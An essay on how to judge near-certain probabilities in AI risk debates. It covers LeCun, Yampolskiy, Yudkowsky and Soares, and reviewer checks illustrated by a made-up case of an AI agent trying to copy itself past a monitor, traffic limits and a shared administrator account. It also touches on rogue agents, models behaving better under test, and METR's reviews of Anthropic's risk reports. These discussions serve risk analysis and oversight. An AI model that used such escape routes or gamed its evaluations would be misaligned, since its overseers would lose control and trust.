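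Another defence is that rejecting the assumption can lead to the doomsday argument, whose conclusion is at least as strange. About 50 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total who will ever live is equally likely to be 100 billion or 100 trillion. Under self-sampling, being roughly the 50 billionth person is 1,000 times more probable if the total is 100 billion. That makes it 99.9% probable that humanity will end early, without any evidence about wars, diseases or technology.

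The self-indication assumption makes the larger total 1,000 times more probable to begin with, so the two factors cancel. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) confirms that they cancel completely, leaving the original probabilities. Brewer and colleagues' rule avoids the philosopher's conclusion but keeps the factor behind the doomsday argument. They accept this because they consider the factor only a mild reason to doubt very large totals, and stronger evidence can easily outweigh it.

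The defence gives a good reason to take the self-indication assumption seriously, but it can't justify odds of a trillion to one. Under Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments, a philosopher who is 90% sure of the assumption, and would otherwise consider the two theories equally probable, should give the second theory a probability of about 95%. To keep the original odds, the philosopher would have to put the chance that the assumption is wrong below about two in a trillion, although specialists have disagreed about it for decades.

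### Measurements and chosen assumptions

Readers can often find the source of a near-certain probability by changing the starting assumptions. Vardanyan and colleagues found that the universe has at least about five times the volume of the Hubble sphere, a region with a radius of roughly 14 billion light-years. They were 99% confident in this under every starting assumption they tried. Their probability that the universe is infinite, calculated from the same data, varied by 31 percentage points across those assumptions.

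A result can pass this check and still depend on which assumption the author chooses. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, used the self-indication assumption to estimate how often civilisations appear that spread from galaxy to galaxy. This assumption gives more weight to high rates, but our own galaxy would already be full if the rate were too high. Together, these two considerations narrow the estimate to a few orders of magnitude, however wide the starting range. If such civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the probability that at least one is visible from Earth is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Olson notes that the self-sampling assumption gives less optimistic estimates.

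More data can correct a measurement. A new survey could double the precision of the curvature estimate, and people who started with different opinions would all have to accept the narrower range. The philosopher can't collect more evidence in this way, because the only observation behind the trillion-to-one odds is the philosopher's own existence, which nobody can repeat.

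## Which near-certain premises about AI can be defended

Five kinds of support can make a premise about AI nearly certain: an existence proof, a physical limit, a definition, a long record of comparable trials, and a checked proof. Each supports some premises well, but people often use it to defend much stronger ones.

### Five grounds for near-certainty

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to an example. Human brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so it is nearly certain that physics allows general intelligence. But this doesn't show when machines will match brains. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert probability of 80% that, before 2100, most of its panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If this happens, the median date is 2050, with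 a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Physical limits can rule out the most extreme outcomes. Growiec and Prettner, discussing the explosive economic growth that some people expect from AI, point out that output can't become infinite in a finite time, so that outcome deserves a probability of practically zero. But such limits are usually far above anything that matters to people. Growiec and Prettner think an economy run by AI could grow by 20% to 30% a year, and at 30% it would be about 500,000 times larger after 50 years.

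A definition can settle a question without any evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if its running costs are at most five times those of equivalent human labour. A system that outperformed every professional but cost six times as much would have zero chance of meeting this definition, though it could still be dangerous. The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year rule similarly affects how a forecast is resolved, but not what AI can do.

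Some definitions make AGI impossible. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) considers a system that could learn any task from data. If every conceivable task counts equally, all learning methods have the same average error, so no machine or human could be a general learner in this sense.

Enough comparable trials can justify a very low probability. Suppose a coding assistant completes three million similar tasks without deleting a customer's data. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a deletion is about one in a million per task. That limit doesn't apply to different kinds of tasks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) stresses that good results in training and testing guarantee nothing if the system later meets situations unlike its training data.

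Landgrebe and Smith also use a gamble from Ole Peters to show how an average can mislead. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round and has 0.5% of the original money after 100 rounds. Average results from thousands of short tests may be an equally poor guide to whether one system will stay safe for years.

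Finally, a near-certain premise can be defended with a checked proof. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. It follows that no safety checker can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever take some harmful action. But engineers don't need to check every possible program, and they can choose to build ones that are easier to check.

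Only definitions and proofs can justify a probability of exactly zero or one, and only for the precise statement they cover. Whether a panel will follow its own definition, for example, is an empirical question. The other three grounds depend on observation, so they can support probabilities very close to zero or one but never equal to either.

### LeCun: people won't build dangerous systems

In 2023 LeCun called the idea that AI poses a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Fortune (2023). He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people but said that people could still switch them off. He also argued that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it".

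LeCun's case is stronger than that sentence suggests. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he compares AI to the first transatlantic jets, which nobody would have filled with passengers without testing them. Airliners became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects future systems to have guardrails that make them safe by design. In October, 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun thinks AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. If he is right, developers will notice dangers while their systems are still weak enough to fix or abandon.

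LeCun also says that a drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", as The Decoder reported. This is a good reply to the assumption that intelligent machines will want power for its own sake. But Growiec and Prettner note that an AI takeover requires no hostility, only a conflict between the AI's objectives and people's, for example over energy or computing power.

The certainty in LeCun's case comes from the premise that everyone who could build a dangerous system will recognise the danger in time and hold back. But developers may not meet the condition "If you realize it's not safe". Suppose they make 100 decisions about whether to release a potentially dangerous system. To keep the total risk of extinction below 0.01%, the average risk per decision must be below one in a million. Even if only 1 in 100 wrong decisions led to extinction, developers would have to get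 fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions wrong.

LeCun's strongest evidence is the record of comparable trials in aviation. But engineers learned partly from crashes, and there were always people left to investigate them. Airliners also turned out well, while passenger airships never became safe enough to survive as a business. The record supports the claim that engineers can make a dangerous technology safe with time and feedback, but not a 99.99% chance that they will do so without one fatal mistake.

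The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents went rogue are modest evidence against the premise. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software. If he is right, the agents weren't plotting anything, but their developers had still trusted containment that didn't work. But these failures also warned developers well before anyone had built a superintelligence, as LeCun's gradual picture predicts.

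A clearer test would be a company releasing a system that its own tests had shown to be seriously dangerous. Someone who thinks such a release is ten times as probable if LeCun's premise is false as if it is true should multiply the odds against the premise by ten when one happens. If several competing companies gave up profitable systems after independent tests found a danger, that would be evidence for the premise.

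### Yampolskiy: control can't last

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building "a perpetual safety machine". He said people would have to write the most complex software ever with "zero bugs" on the first try, then keep it free of bugs for a century or more. His 2020 paper *On Controllability of AI* makes the more cautious claim that advanced AI can't be "fully controlled".

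The strongest version of this argument is that risk accumulates over time. A superintelligent system would keep learning and changing, people would keep trying to misuse it, and one failure might be irreversible. If the risk of such a failure is the same every year, however small, the chance of avoiding one shrinks towards zero over time, so the probability of eventual failure is exactly 1.

The same argument gives a much lower probability for any particular century. A risk of 0.1% a year compounds to more than 99.99% over 10,000 years but less than 10% over 100. The table shows the constant annual risk that would produce different probabilities of catastrophe over a century, assuming superintelligence existed throughout.

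| Probability of catastrophe within 100 years | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22% |
| 99% | 4.5% |
| 99.99% | 8.8% |
| 99.999999% | 16.8% |

Yampolskiy's published figures require a high annual risk as well as a long time. Failure isn't certain even over unlimited time if the annual risk falls fast enough. If the risk is 1% in the first year and then halves every year, the annual risks add up to 2%, and the chance of never having a failure is about 98%.

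The certainty therefore comes from the premise that the annual risk will stay high. Yampolskiy supports this premise with impossibility proofs and the analogy with perpetual motion. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but neither it nor any known law of physics sets a minimum risk for a system that engineers have designed to be checkable. People could also lack full control of an AI without being killed by it, since a bug can be minor.

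*The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives a more formal argument for impossibility, with separate barriers to finding, checking and learning a safe system. Applying any such theorem to real AI requires showing that the systems developers want to build are among the hard cases.

Recent events don't settle the matter. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher who has warned of existential risk, told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year because his research pointed to a technical solution. His opinion is informed, but nobody has shown that the solution works on superintelligence. The rogue agents are some evidence for Yampolskiy's view, though they are much weaker than a superintelligence would be.

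A checked proof that a realistic learning system would keep a safety property however it modified itself would be much stronger evidence that lasting control is possible. Suppose such a proof is ten times as likely if lasting control is possible as if it is not. An estimate of 99.99% should then fall to about 99.9%, which makes survival ten times as likely.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: if anyone builds it

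In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", nobody will survive.

They argue that developers don't write an AI's goals but adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, and that whatever goals emerge may only resemble the intended ones. The book compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have uses for the resources people need to live, and it would win any conflict. Growiec and Prettner summarise a further step, that developers have to solve the problem on the "first critical try" because they can't correct an AI that has already taken control.

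Near-certain forecasts of catastrophe depend on two premises. The first is that current methods will practically always produce goals that are wrong enough to be fatal, and the second is that fixes that work on weaker systems will fail on one powerful enough to be fatal. Evolution shows that selection *can* produce unintended goals, but one example can't show that every training process will. Growiec and Prettner add that there are many ways to get an AI's goals wrong and only one way to get them right. But counting the ways gives a probability only if they are about equally likely, and training is meant to make some outcomes much more likely than others.

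The philosopher William MacAskill made related objections in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argued that developers, unlike evolution, can test an AI in many situations and retrain it, and that the book relied too much on a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no test on a weak system reproduces the situation in which an AI could really take over. This is a serious reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show that they are nearly worthless, as a probability near 100% requires.

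In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) replies to a different paper but attacks a premise the book also needs, that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects a former AI company employee's warning that the human species might not be here in five years. This dispute is about timing, so someone could agree with Marcus and still accept everything in the book.

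The rogue agents have little bearing on this dispute, because Yudkowsky and Soares and many of their critics all expect weak systems to misbehave and developers to patch them. The likelihood ratio is therefore not far from 1. Blind tests would be more informative. One team could train hidden goals into AI models, and another could try to find and remove them without knowing what they were. Suppose the second team kept succeeding as the models became more capable, and this was ten times as probable if the critics were right as if they were wrong. Someone who had been 99% confident that the critics were wrong should then drop to about 91%.

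One difficulty is the phrase "anything remotely like current techniques". If a new method succeeded, defenders of the claim could say that the method was not remotely like current ones. The claim would then be true by definition, and no one could use it to judge whether the next system is safe.

Even if superintelligence built with something like current techniques would almost certainly cause extinction, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, extinction itself wouldn't be nearly certain. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2100 and a 70% chance that, if it does, its makers use such techniques. With a 99% chance of extinction under those conditions, this route adds only about 55 percentage points to the overall probability. Yudkowsky and Soares also campaign for an international ban on building superintelligence, which would be pointless if they were certain that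 someone will build it.

### A proof that AI can't learn to be human-like

Some people are nearly certain that the danger won't arise, because they think machines can't match human intelligence. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they "formally prove" that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the time and data it needs grow unmanageably as the problem gets larger. They accept that it is possible in principle, but call it "astronomically unlikely" that any AI built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind.

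They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She must find a program of limited size that does slightly better than chance:

*P(the program's behaviour is human-like) ≥ chance level + a small margin*

The chance level is the share of all possible behaviours that a human might show in that situation. Dr. Ingenia only needs a non-negligible chance of success.

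The proof is by contradiction and uses a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. Someone receives data and a promise that either a small program can predict the answers perfectly or no small program can do noticeably better than guessing, and has to determine which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could solve the puzzle quickly by running the method on the data and checking whether the resulting program beat guessing. That would contradict Hirahara's result, so no such method can exist.

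Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in a proof that machine learning cannot produce AGI. The proof requires a method that can learn from *any* data a computer can quickly generate, but its conclusion is about data on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The same proof would show that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, though this is easy to learn.

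The near-certainty therefore comes from the unproved premise that human behaviour is about as hard to learn as the hardest possible data. The checked proof that seems to support the claim proves a different one. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and thinks repairing the argument would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of learning methods designed for the data's structure.

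The proof also assumes that problems like Hirahara's have no fast solution, which would be false if P = NP. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that this assumption is awkward here because a physical process on Earth has already produced humans. If producing human-level language were intractable for every physical process, either P = NP or our existence was an extraordinary fluke. This argument counts against the broad claim that nothing could feasibly produce such minds, but it is weaker against the theorem itself, because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour.

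The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 left P ≠ NP open, so the theorem still holds under its assumptions. But it removed a common reason for thinking that such problems need exponential time. Existing language models are also a problem for van Rooij and colleagues' claim that today's AIs fail even their low standard, because the models routinely give sensible replies to questions and a random string of letters almost never would. Van Rooij and colleagues' best defence is that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, so success in simple ones doesn't refute it.

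A repaired proof that used a definition of human behaviour other researchers accepted could easily raise the odds of intractability tenfold. An AI that stayed human-like under hostile testing, in longer and less familiar situations, could lower them by the same factor. Neither result would settle how dangerous AI is, because a system doesn't need to think like a human to prove the Riemann hypothesis or break into power stations.

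Landgrebe and Smith go further than van Rooij and colleagues and call AGI "mathematically impossible". They agree that the mind is physical but argue that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions for a brain, which has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They are probably right, but engineers may not need a model of the brain, just as they built aeroplanes without modelling a bird. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that past data can't prepare a machine for an open-ended world. But people learn from past experience too, so unless people and machines differ in some further way, this argument would also rule out human intelligence.

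The warning that AI developers' benchmark scores can mislead is easier to defend. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular coding benchmark and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, along with signs that models had seen some solutions in training. But exposure to known solutions can't explain AI's proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes result, because there were no earlier solutions to copy.

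### Do experts worry less because they know less?

Field's survey of 111 AI experts tested whether their views of AI risk vary with their knowledge of safety research. Most invitees had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements. Field didn't ask for probabilities, so the survey can't show whether p(doom) varies with that knowledge.

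Only 21% of the experts surveyed knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Experts who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

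The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among experts who knew the term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the first group had only about 25 people, so the 15% represents about four of them.

Worry could also lead people to read about safety, instead of the other way round. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics. This small group may have produced much of the correlation.

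Field also had participants read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and then rate the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Still, the result suggests that a few pages of argument won't bring LeCun and Yampolskiy much closer together.

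## How a reviewer should challenge a zero or a one

A reviewer can find out what a near-certain probability is based on, and whether a decision depends on it, without changing anyone's mind about AI. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because some extreme numbers turn out to be rounding errors and others affect no decision.

Suppose an AI company wants to let an AI agent work on its servers. The company estimates a 2% chance each year that the agent will try to copy itself to an outside computer, and expects an escaped copy to do $10 billion of damage. The safety memo lists a 99.9% chance that the monitoring system will catch such an attempt. For $4 million a year, the company could also have a person approve every large outgoing transfer, which would stop almost every copy that got past the monitoring system. But the company's spreadsheet accepts only whole percentages, so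 someone entered 100% for the monitoring system, and the expected damage came out at zero. All these numbers are invented.

### Find out what the number means

The reviewer should first ask the author what the zero stands for. It could mean that a miss is impossible, that a miss is too rare to bother with, or that its probability was rounded down. In this case the author agrees that a miss is possible. Employees staged 2,000 escape attempts, and the monitor raised an alarm in 1,998 of them, or 99.9%, which was rounded up to 100%.

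"Catch" is also ambiguous. The tests counted alarms, but an alarm at three in the morning is useful only if someone stops the transfer before it finishes.

The next step is to restate the number as odds, because 99.9% and 99% look alike on the page but are 999 to 1 and 99 to 1. If the author made a thousand claims with 99.9% confidence, only one should be wrong. Few people's judgement is that reliable, as the 1977 experiments on overconfidence showed.

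After restating the number, the reviewer should also ask what happens once in a thousand times. If the monitor has a 0.1% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, an agent that tries 100 times has a 9.5% chance of getting through at least once. If there is instead a 0.1% chance that the monitor doesn't work at all, and otherwise it never misses, the agent's chance is 0.1% however many times it tries. The memo assumes a single attempt, and the reviewer should ask why. The calculations below keep that assumption.

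### Ask what supports it

The support for a near-certain premise shows how far to trust it and what could overturn it. The company has a record of comparable trials, which is one of the five grounds that can support such a premise. With two misses in 2,000 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 0.3%. The tests therefore support a figure of 99.7% or better, but only for attempts like the staged ones. A capable agent may think of methods that the employees didn't.

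### List the ways it could fail

People who have tested for one kind of failure tend to forget the others, so the reviewer should ask for a list of ways the premise could be false, with a probability for each and the reason for it.

| How a copy could get out | Basis for the estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses a familiar method | 2 misses in 2,000 tests | 0.1% |
| The monitor is down | 44 hours of downtime last year | 0.5% |
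| Staff respond too late | 1 late response in 100 drills | 1% |
| The agent uses an unfamiliar method | Judgement: 10% chance that it does, 25% chance that the monitor then misses it | 2.5% |

If these failures are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 4%. That lowers the odds that the company stops the copy from 999 to 1 to about 24 to 1. The three entries based on records contribute 1.6 percentage points, and the rest comes from judgement.

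The 44 hours include only the downtime that somebody noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a 186-page company document, mentions that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier.

No such list is complete. Jackson and colleagues explain that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most kinds of failure in advance. That assumption works well for a reactor with familiar components but poorly for language models, which can fail in ways that hide their own errors. They describe a method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues that looks for risks by working forward from what an AI system can do and backward from the harm. In the example, someone working backward from "a copy is running on an outside computer" might remember a contractor's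 laptop that the monitor doesn't cover.

### Check whether the decision depends on it

The reviewer can now replace the spreadsheet's zero with several floors and recalculate with each, because a single floor chosen by the reviewer would also be arbitrary.

| Chance that an attempt gets through | Chance of an escape each year | Expected damage each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 | $20,000 |
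| 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 | $200,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | $2 million |
| 4% | 1 in 1,250 | $8 million |
| 10% | 1 in 500 | $20 million |

Human approval costs $4 million a year, so it is worth buying at 4% but not at 1%. The exact point at which the decision changes is:

*break-even probability = cost of the precaution ÷ (probability of an attempt × damage)*

The break-even point is $4 million ÷ (0.02 × $10 billion), or 2%. Two people who disagree about whether the company would stop 99% or 99.9% of attempts therefore don't need to settle it, because neither figure justifies human approval. The 1.6% from records is also below 2%. Only the guess about unfamiliar methods raises the total above 2%, so that guess deserves the most attention.

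The break-even point depends on the other inputs as well. If an escaped copy would do $100 billion of damage, it falls to 0.2%.

The same check works on near-certain forecasts of disaster. Suppose someone would stop saving for retirement if they thought AI had more than a 50% chance of killing everyone first. They would stop whether they put the chance at 90% or 99.9%. But the difference matters a lot if they are considering a donation to a project that can do good only if humanity survives. Humanity has a 10% chance of surviving under the first forecast and a 0.1% chance under the second, so the project's expected benefit is 100 times as large under the first.

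### Look for a second argument

A second argument helps most when it would hold even if the first one failed. Another 2,000 tests by the same employees would add little, because they would probably overlook the same methods.

Suppose the company's network also limits outgoing traffic to 100 gigabytes a day, and someone checks the traffic totals every morning. Copying the 2,000-gigabyte AI model would then take 20 days. This argument doesn't depend on the monitor recognising anything. If there is a 5% chance that the traffic limit and the daily checks fail, independently of the monitor, an attempt has a 4% × 5%, or 0.2%, chance of getting through.

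But one administrator account controls both the monitor and the traffic limit. If the agent has a 0.5% chance of taking over that account, the total rises to about 0.7%. This is still below the break-even point of 2%, so the company can reasonably do without human approval. The memo's decision was right, but its 99.9% figure did not justify it.

### Write down what would change it

Authors should say in advance which results would raise or lower their probability, because unwelcome results are easy to explain away afterwards. If the monitor were the only defence, the obvious test would be to hire outsiders to try unfamiliar methods. If it caught all of a hundred such attempts, that would put an upper limit of about 3% on its miss rate for those methods. The last entry in the list of failures would then be at most 0.3%, and the total would drop to 1.9%, just below the break-even point.

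With the traffic limit in place, this test matters much less. Even if half of the unfamiliar methods got past the monitor, the overall probability would be only about 0.8%. An audit of the administrator account would be more useful, because human approval is worthwhile if the agent's chance of taking over the account is above about 1.8%. The memo should include that figure and a date for the audit.

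Few published claims about AI are this specific. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

### Feynman and the Space Shuttle

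The physicist Richard Feynman used several of these checks in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its seven crew members in January 1986. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's management. He restated the management figure as one shuttle lost in 300 years of daily launches.

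The engineers disagreed about how likely the main engines were to fail. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Management again said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman then asked what supported the low figure. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Because that count included the early flights of new designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature rockets, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that with a crew "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

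He also found that officials had changed what counted as a failure. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely. By that definition, no engine had failed. On earlier flights, hot gas had worn away the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case by a third of the seal's radius. Officials spoke of a "safety factor of three" because a seal in a test had survived until the damage was three times as deep. Feynman objected that the seals weren't designed to wear away at all, so any damage showed that something was wrong.

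His estimate for the engines shows how to price failures nobody has thought of. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period. Engineers had apparently fixed many of the causes. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this gives:

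*500 ÷ 250,000 = 1 in 500 per engine per mission*

A mission uses three engines, though it could survive some engine failures. Feynman concluded that surprises alone ruled out an estimate below 1 in 500 for the chance of mission failure. That limit is 200 times management's estimate.

Feynman did praise the Shuttle's software checks, in which an independent group tested each new version as if it were a critical customer. The group had found unexpected errors only about six times, and each discovery led to a careful investigation.

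The Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and two ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68. Challenger was lost on the 25th mission and Columbia on the 113th, in 2003. The fairest test of the two estimates counts only the 110 flights after Challenger, because its loss prompted the investigation. Only Columbia was lost in those flights. The probability of exactly one loss is 37% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight and 0.11% under management's 1 in 100,000, so the later flights favour the engineers' figure by a factor of more than 300. NASA had redesigned the boosters by then, which should have brought the risk closer to management's estimate.

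### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A reviewer can also accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by its models at "low". In October METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

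They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason a probability is low determines how long the number will hold. If the risk is low because training has made the models trustworthy, it may stay low when the next model is more capable, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause the outcome, every improvement in capability weakens the case for a low number.

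Anthropic's argument also shows why a reviewer should look for shared assumptions. The report calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four arguments, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Suppose someone starts at 50%, and each "unlikely" argument alone would lower that to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" argument to 35%. If the arguments are independent, all four together lower the probability to about 1.8%.

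The two stronger arguments are experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones. Both could fail if models behave better when they notice a test, which Anthropic lists as a limitation. If the two count as one argument, the probability is about 6.8%. In its March review of an earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also questioned, for the same reason, whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough.

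METR's reviewers reached a similarly divided verdict in May on Anthropic's February report, which had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report relied on a staff survey with too few participants and poor framing, and that it counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Neither reason depended on the survey.

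For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Anthropic provided extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

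### Risks made from nothing

A reviewer who has seen many overconfident forecasts may start raising every tiny probability to 1% out of caution, but 1% is often far too high. Airlines operate more than 35 million flights a year, so a 1% chance of a crash on each would mean more than 350,000 crashes a year.

The errors also add up. If a reviewer lists 100 independent ways for a system to fail, each with a true probability of one in a billion, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 10 million. If the reviewer raises each probability to 1%, that chance becomes 63%. The reviewer could get almost any result by making the list longer.

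In the monitoring example, someone might suggest that lightning could disable the monitor, and nothing else, at the moment of an escape attempt. If the real probability is one in a billion, it has no effect on the decision. The company's records give a total of 1.6%, and entering the lightning as 1% would raise that to 2.6%. If the company had nothing else to consider, it would then spend $4 million a year because of a hazard for which there was no evidence.

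A floor therefore needs a reason, just as a zero does. The usual reason is that the argument for a tiny number might be wrong. But the reviewer then has to estimate the risk if the argument is wrong, and in the lightning case that risk is still very small.

### Pascal's mugging

Fixed floors cause even more trouble when the stakes are unlimited. Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is only a 1 in a quadrillion chance that this is true. But the expected gain is still 1,000 happy days, which is worth far more than the wallet, so he should hand it over if he maximizes expected value.

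A floor on probabilities makes Pascal's mugging easier. If Pascal never assigns a probability below one in a million, a mugger who wants $10 only has to promise more than $10 million. Even a promise of $10 trillion can't push Pascal's probability below that floor.

Without a floor, Pascal can lower the probability as the promise grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to do this when other people's lives are at stake. If one person can decide the fate of *N* others, at most about one person in *N* can be in that position. Before looking at any other evidence, Pascal should therefore put his chance of being that person at no more than about 1 in *N*. The expected number of lives at stake then stops growing with *N*. This reply is weaker when the promise concerns only Pascal's own life, as in Bostrom's story.

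Concern about AI isn't automatically a Pascal's mugging. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% is not relying on a tiny probability, even if critics think the number is wrong. The comparison fits better when someone defends a project by multiplying a one-in-a-trillion chance of success by the value of trillions of future lives.

### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however large the stakes. On this view, Pascal should keep his wallet in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. Anyone who always maximizes expected value can end up giving away everything they own for prizes they will almost certainly never receive. Since they live only once, a high average payoff over many lifetimes does little to compensate them.

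The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, and its supporters have disagreed widely about how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk he said such men ignore. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

The choice of threshold matters for AI. LeCun's "less than 0.01%" is below Buffon's threshold, so Buffon's rule would allow people to ignore the risk completely, but Monton's wouldn't. Even the lowest nonzero forecast of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament, 1 in 100 billion, is 20,000 times Monton's threshold.

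### The case against ignoring them

A threshold for ignoring small probabilities can give different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in the next year is above Buffon's threshold. But the chance in any particular hour of that year is only about 1 in 9 million, and someone who ignored every hour would ignore the whole year. The rule has to specify which possibilities to combine before applying the threshold.

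Petra Kosonen raises a different objection in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, showing that people who ignore small probabilities can be led to pay for nothing. Suppose someone ignores any probability below 1 in 10,000 and owns a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of getting through a first draw, then a 1 in 200 chance of winning $1 million. The overall chance of winning is 1 in 20,000, so they consider the ticket worthless. They would pay 50 cents to exchange it for one that pays $100 if the first draw succeeds.

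If the first draw succeeds, the old ticket has a 1 in 200 chance of $1 million, which is well above their threshold. They now give up the $100 ticket and pay another $100 to get the old one back, so they have paid twice to end up with the ticket they started with. Someone who saw this coming could refuse the first exchange, but Kosonen considers several ways of avoiding exploitation and concludes that the problem still makes discounting less plausible.

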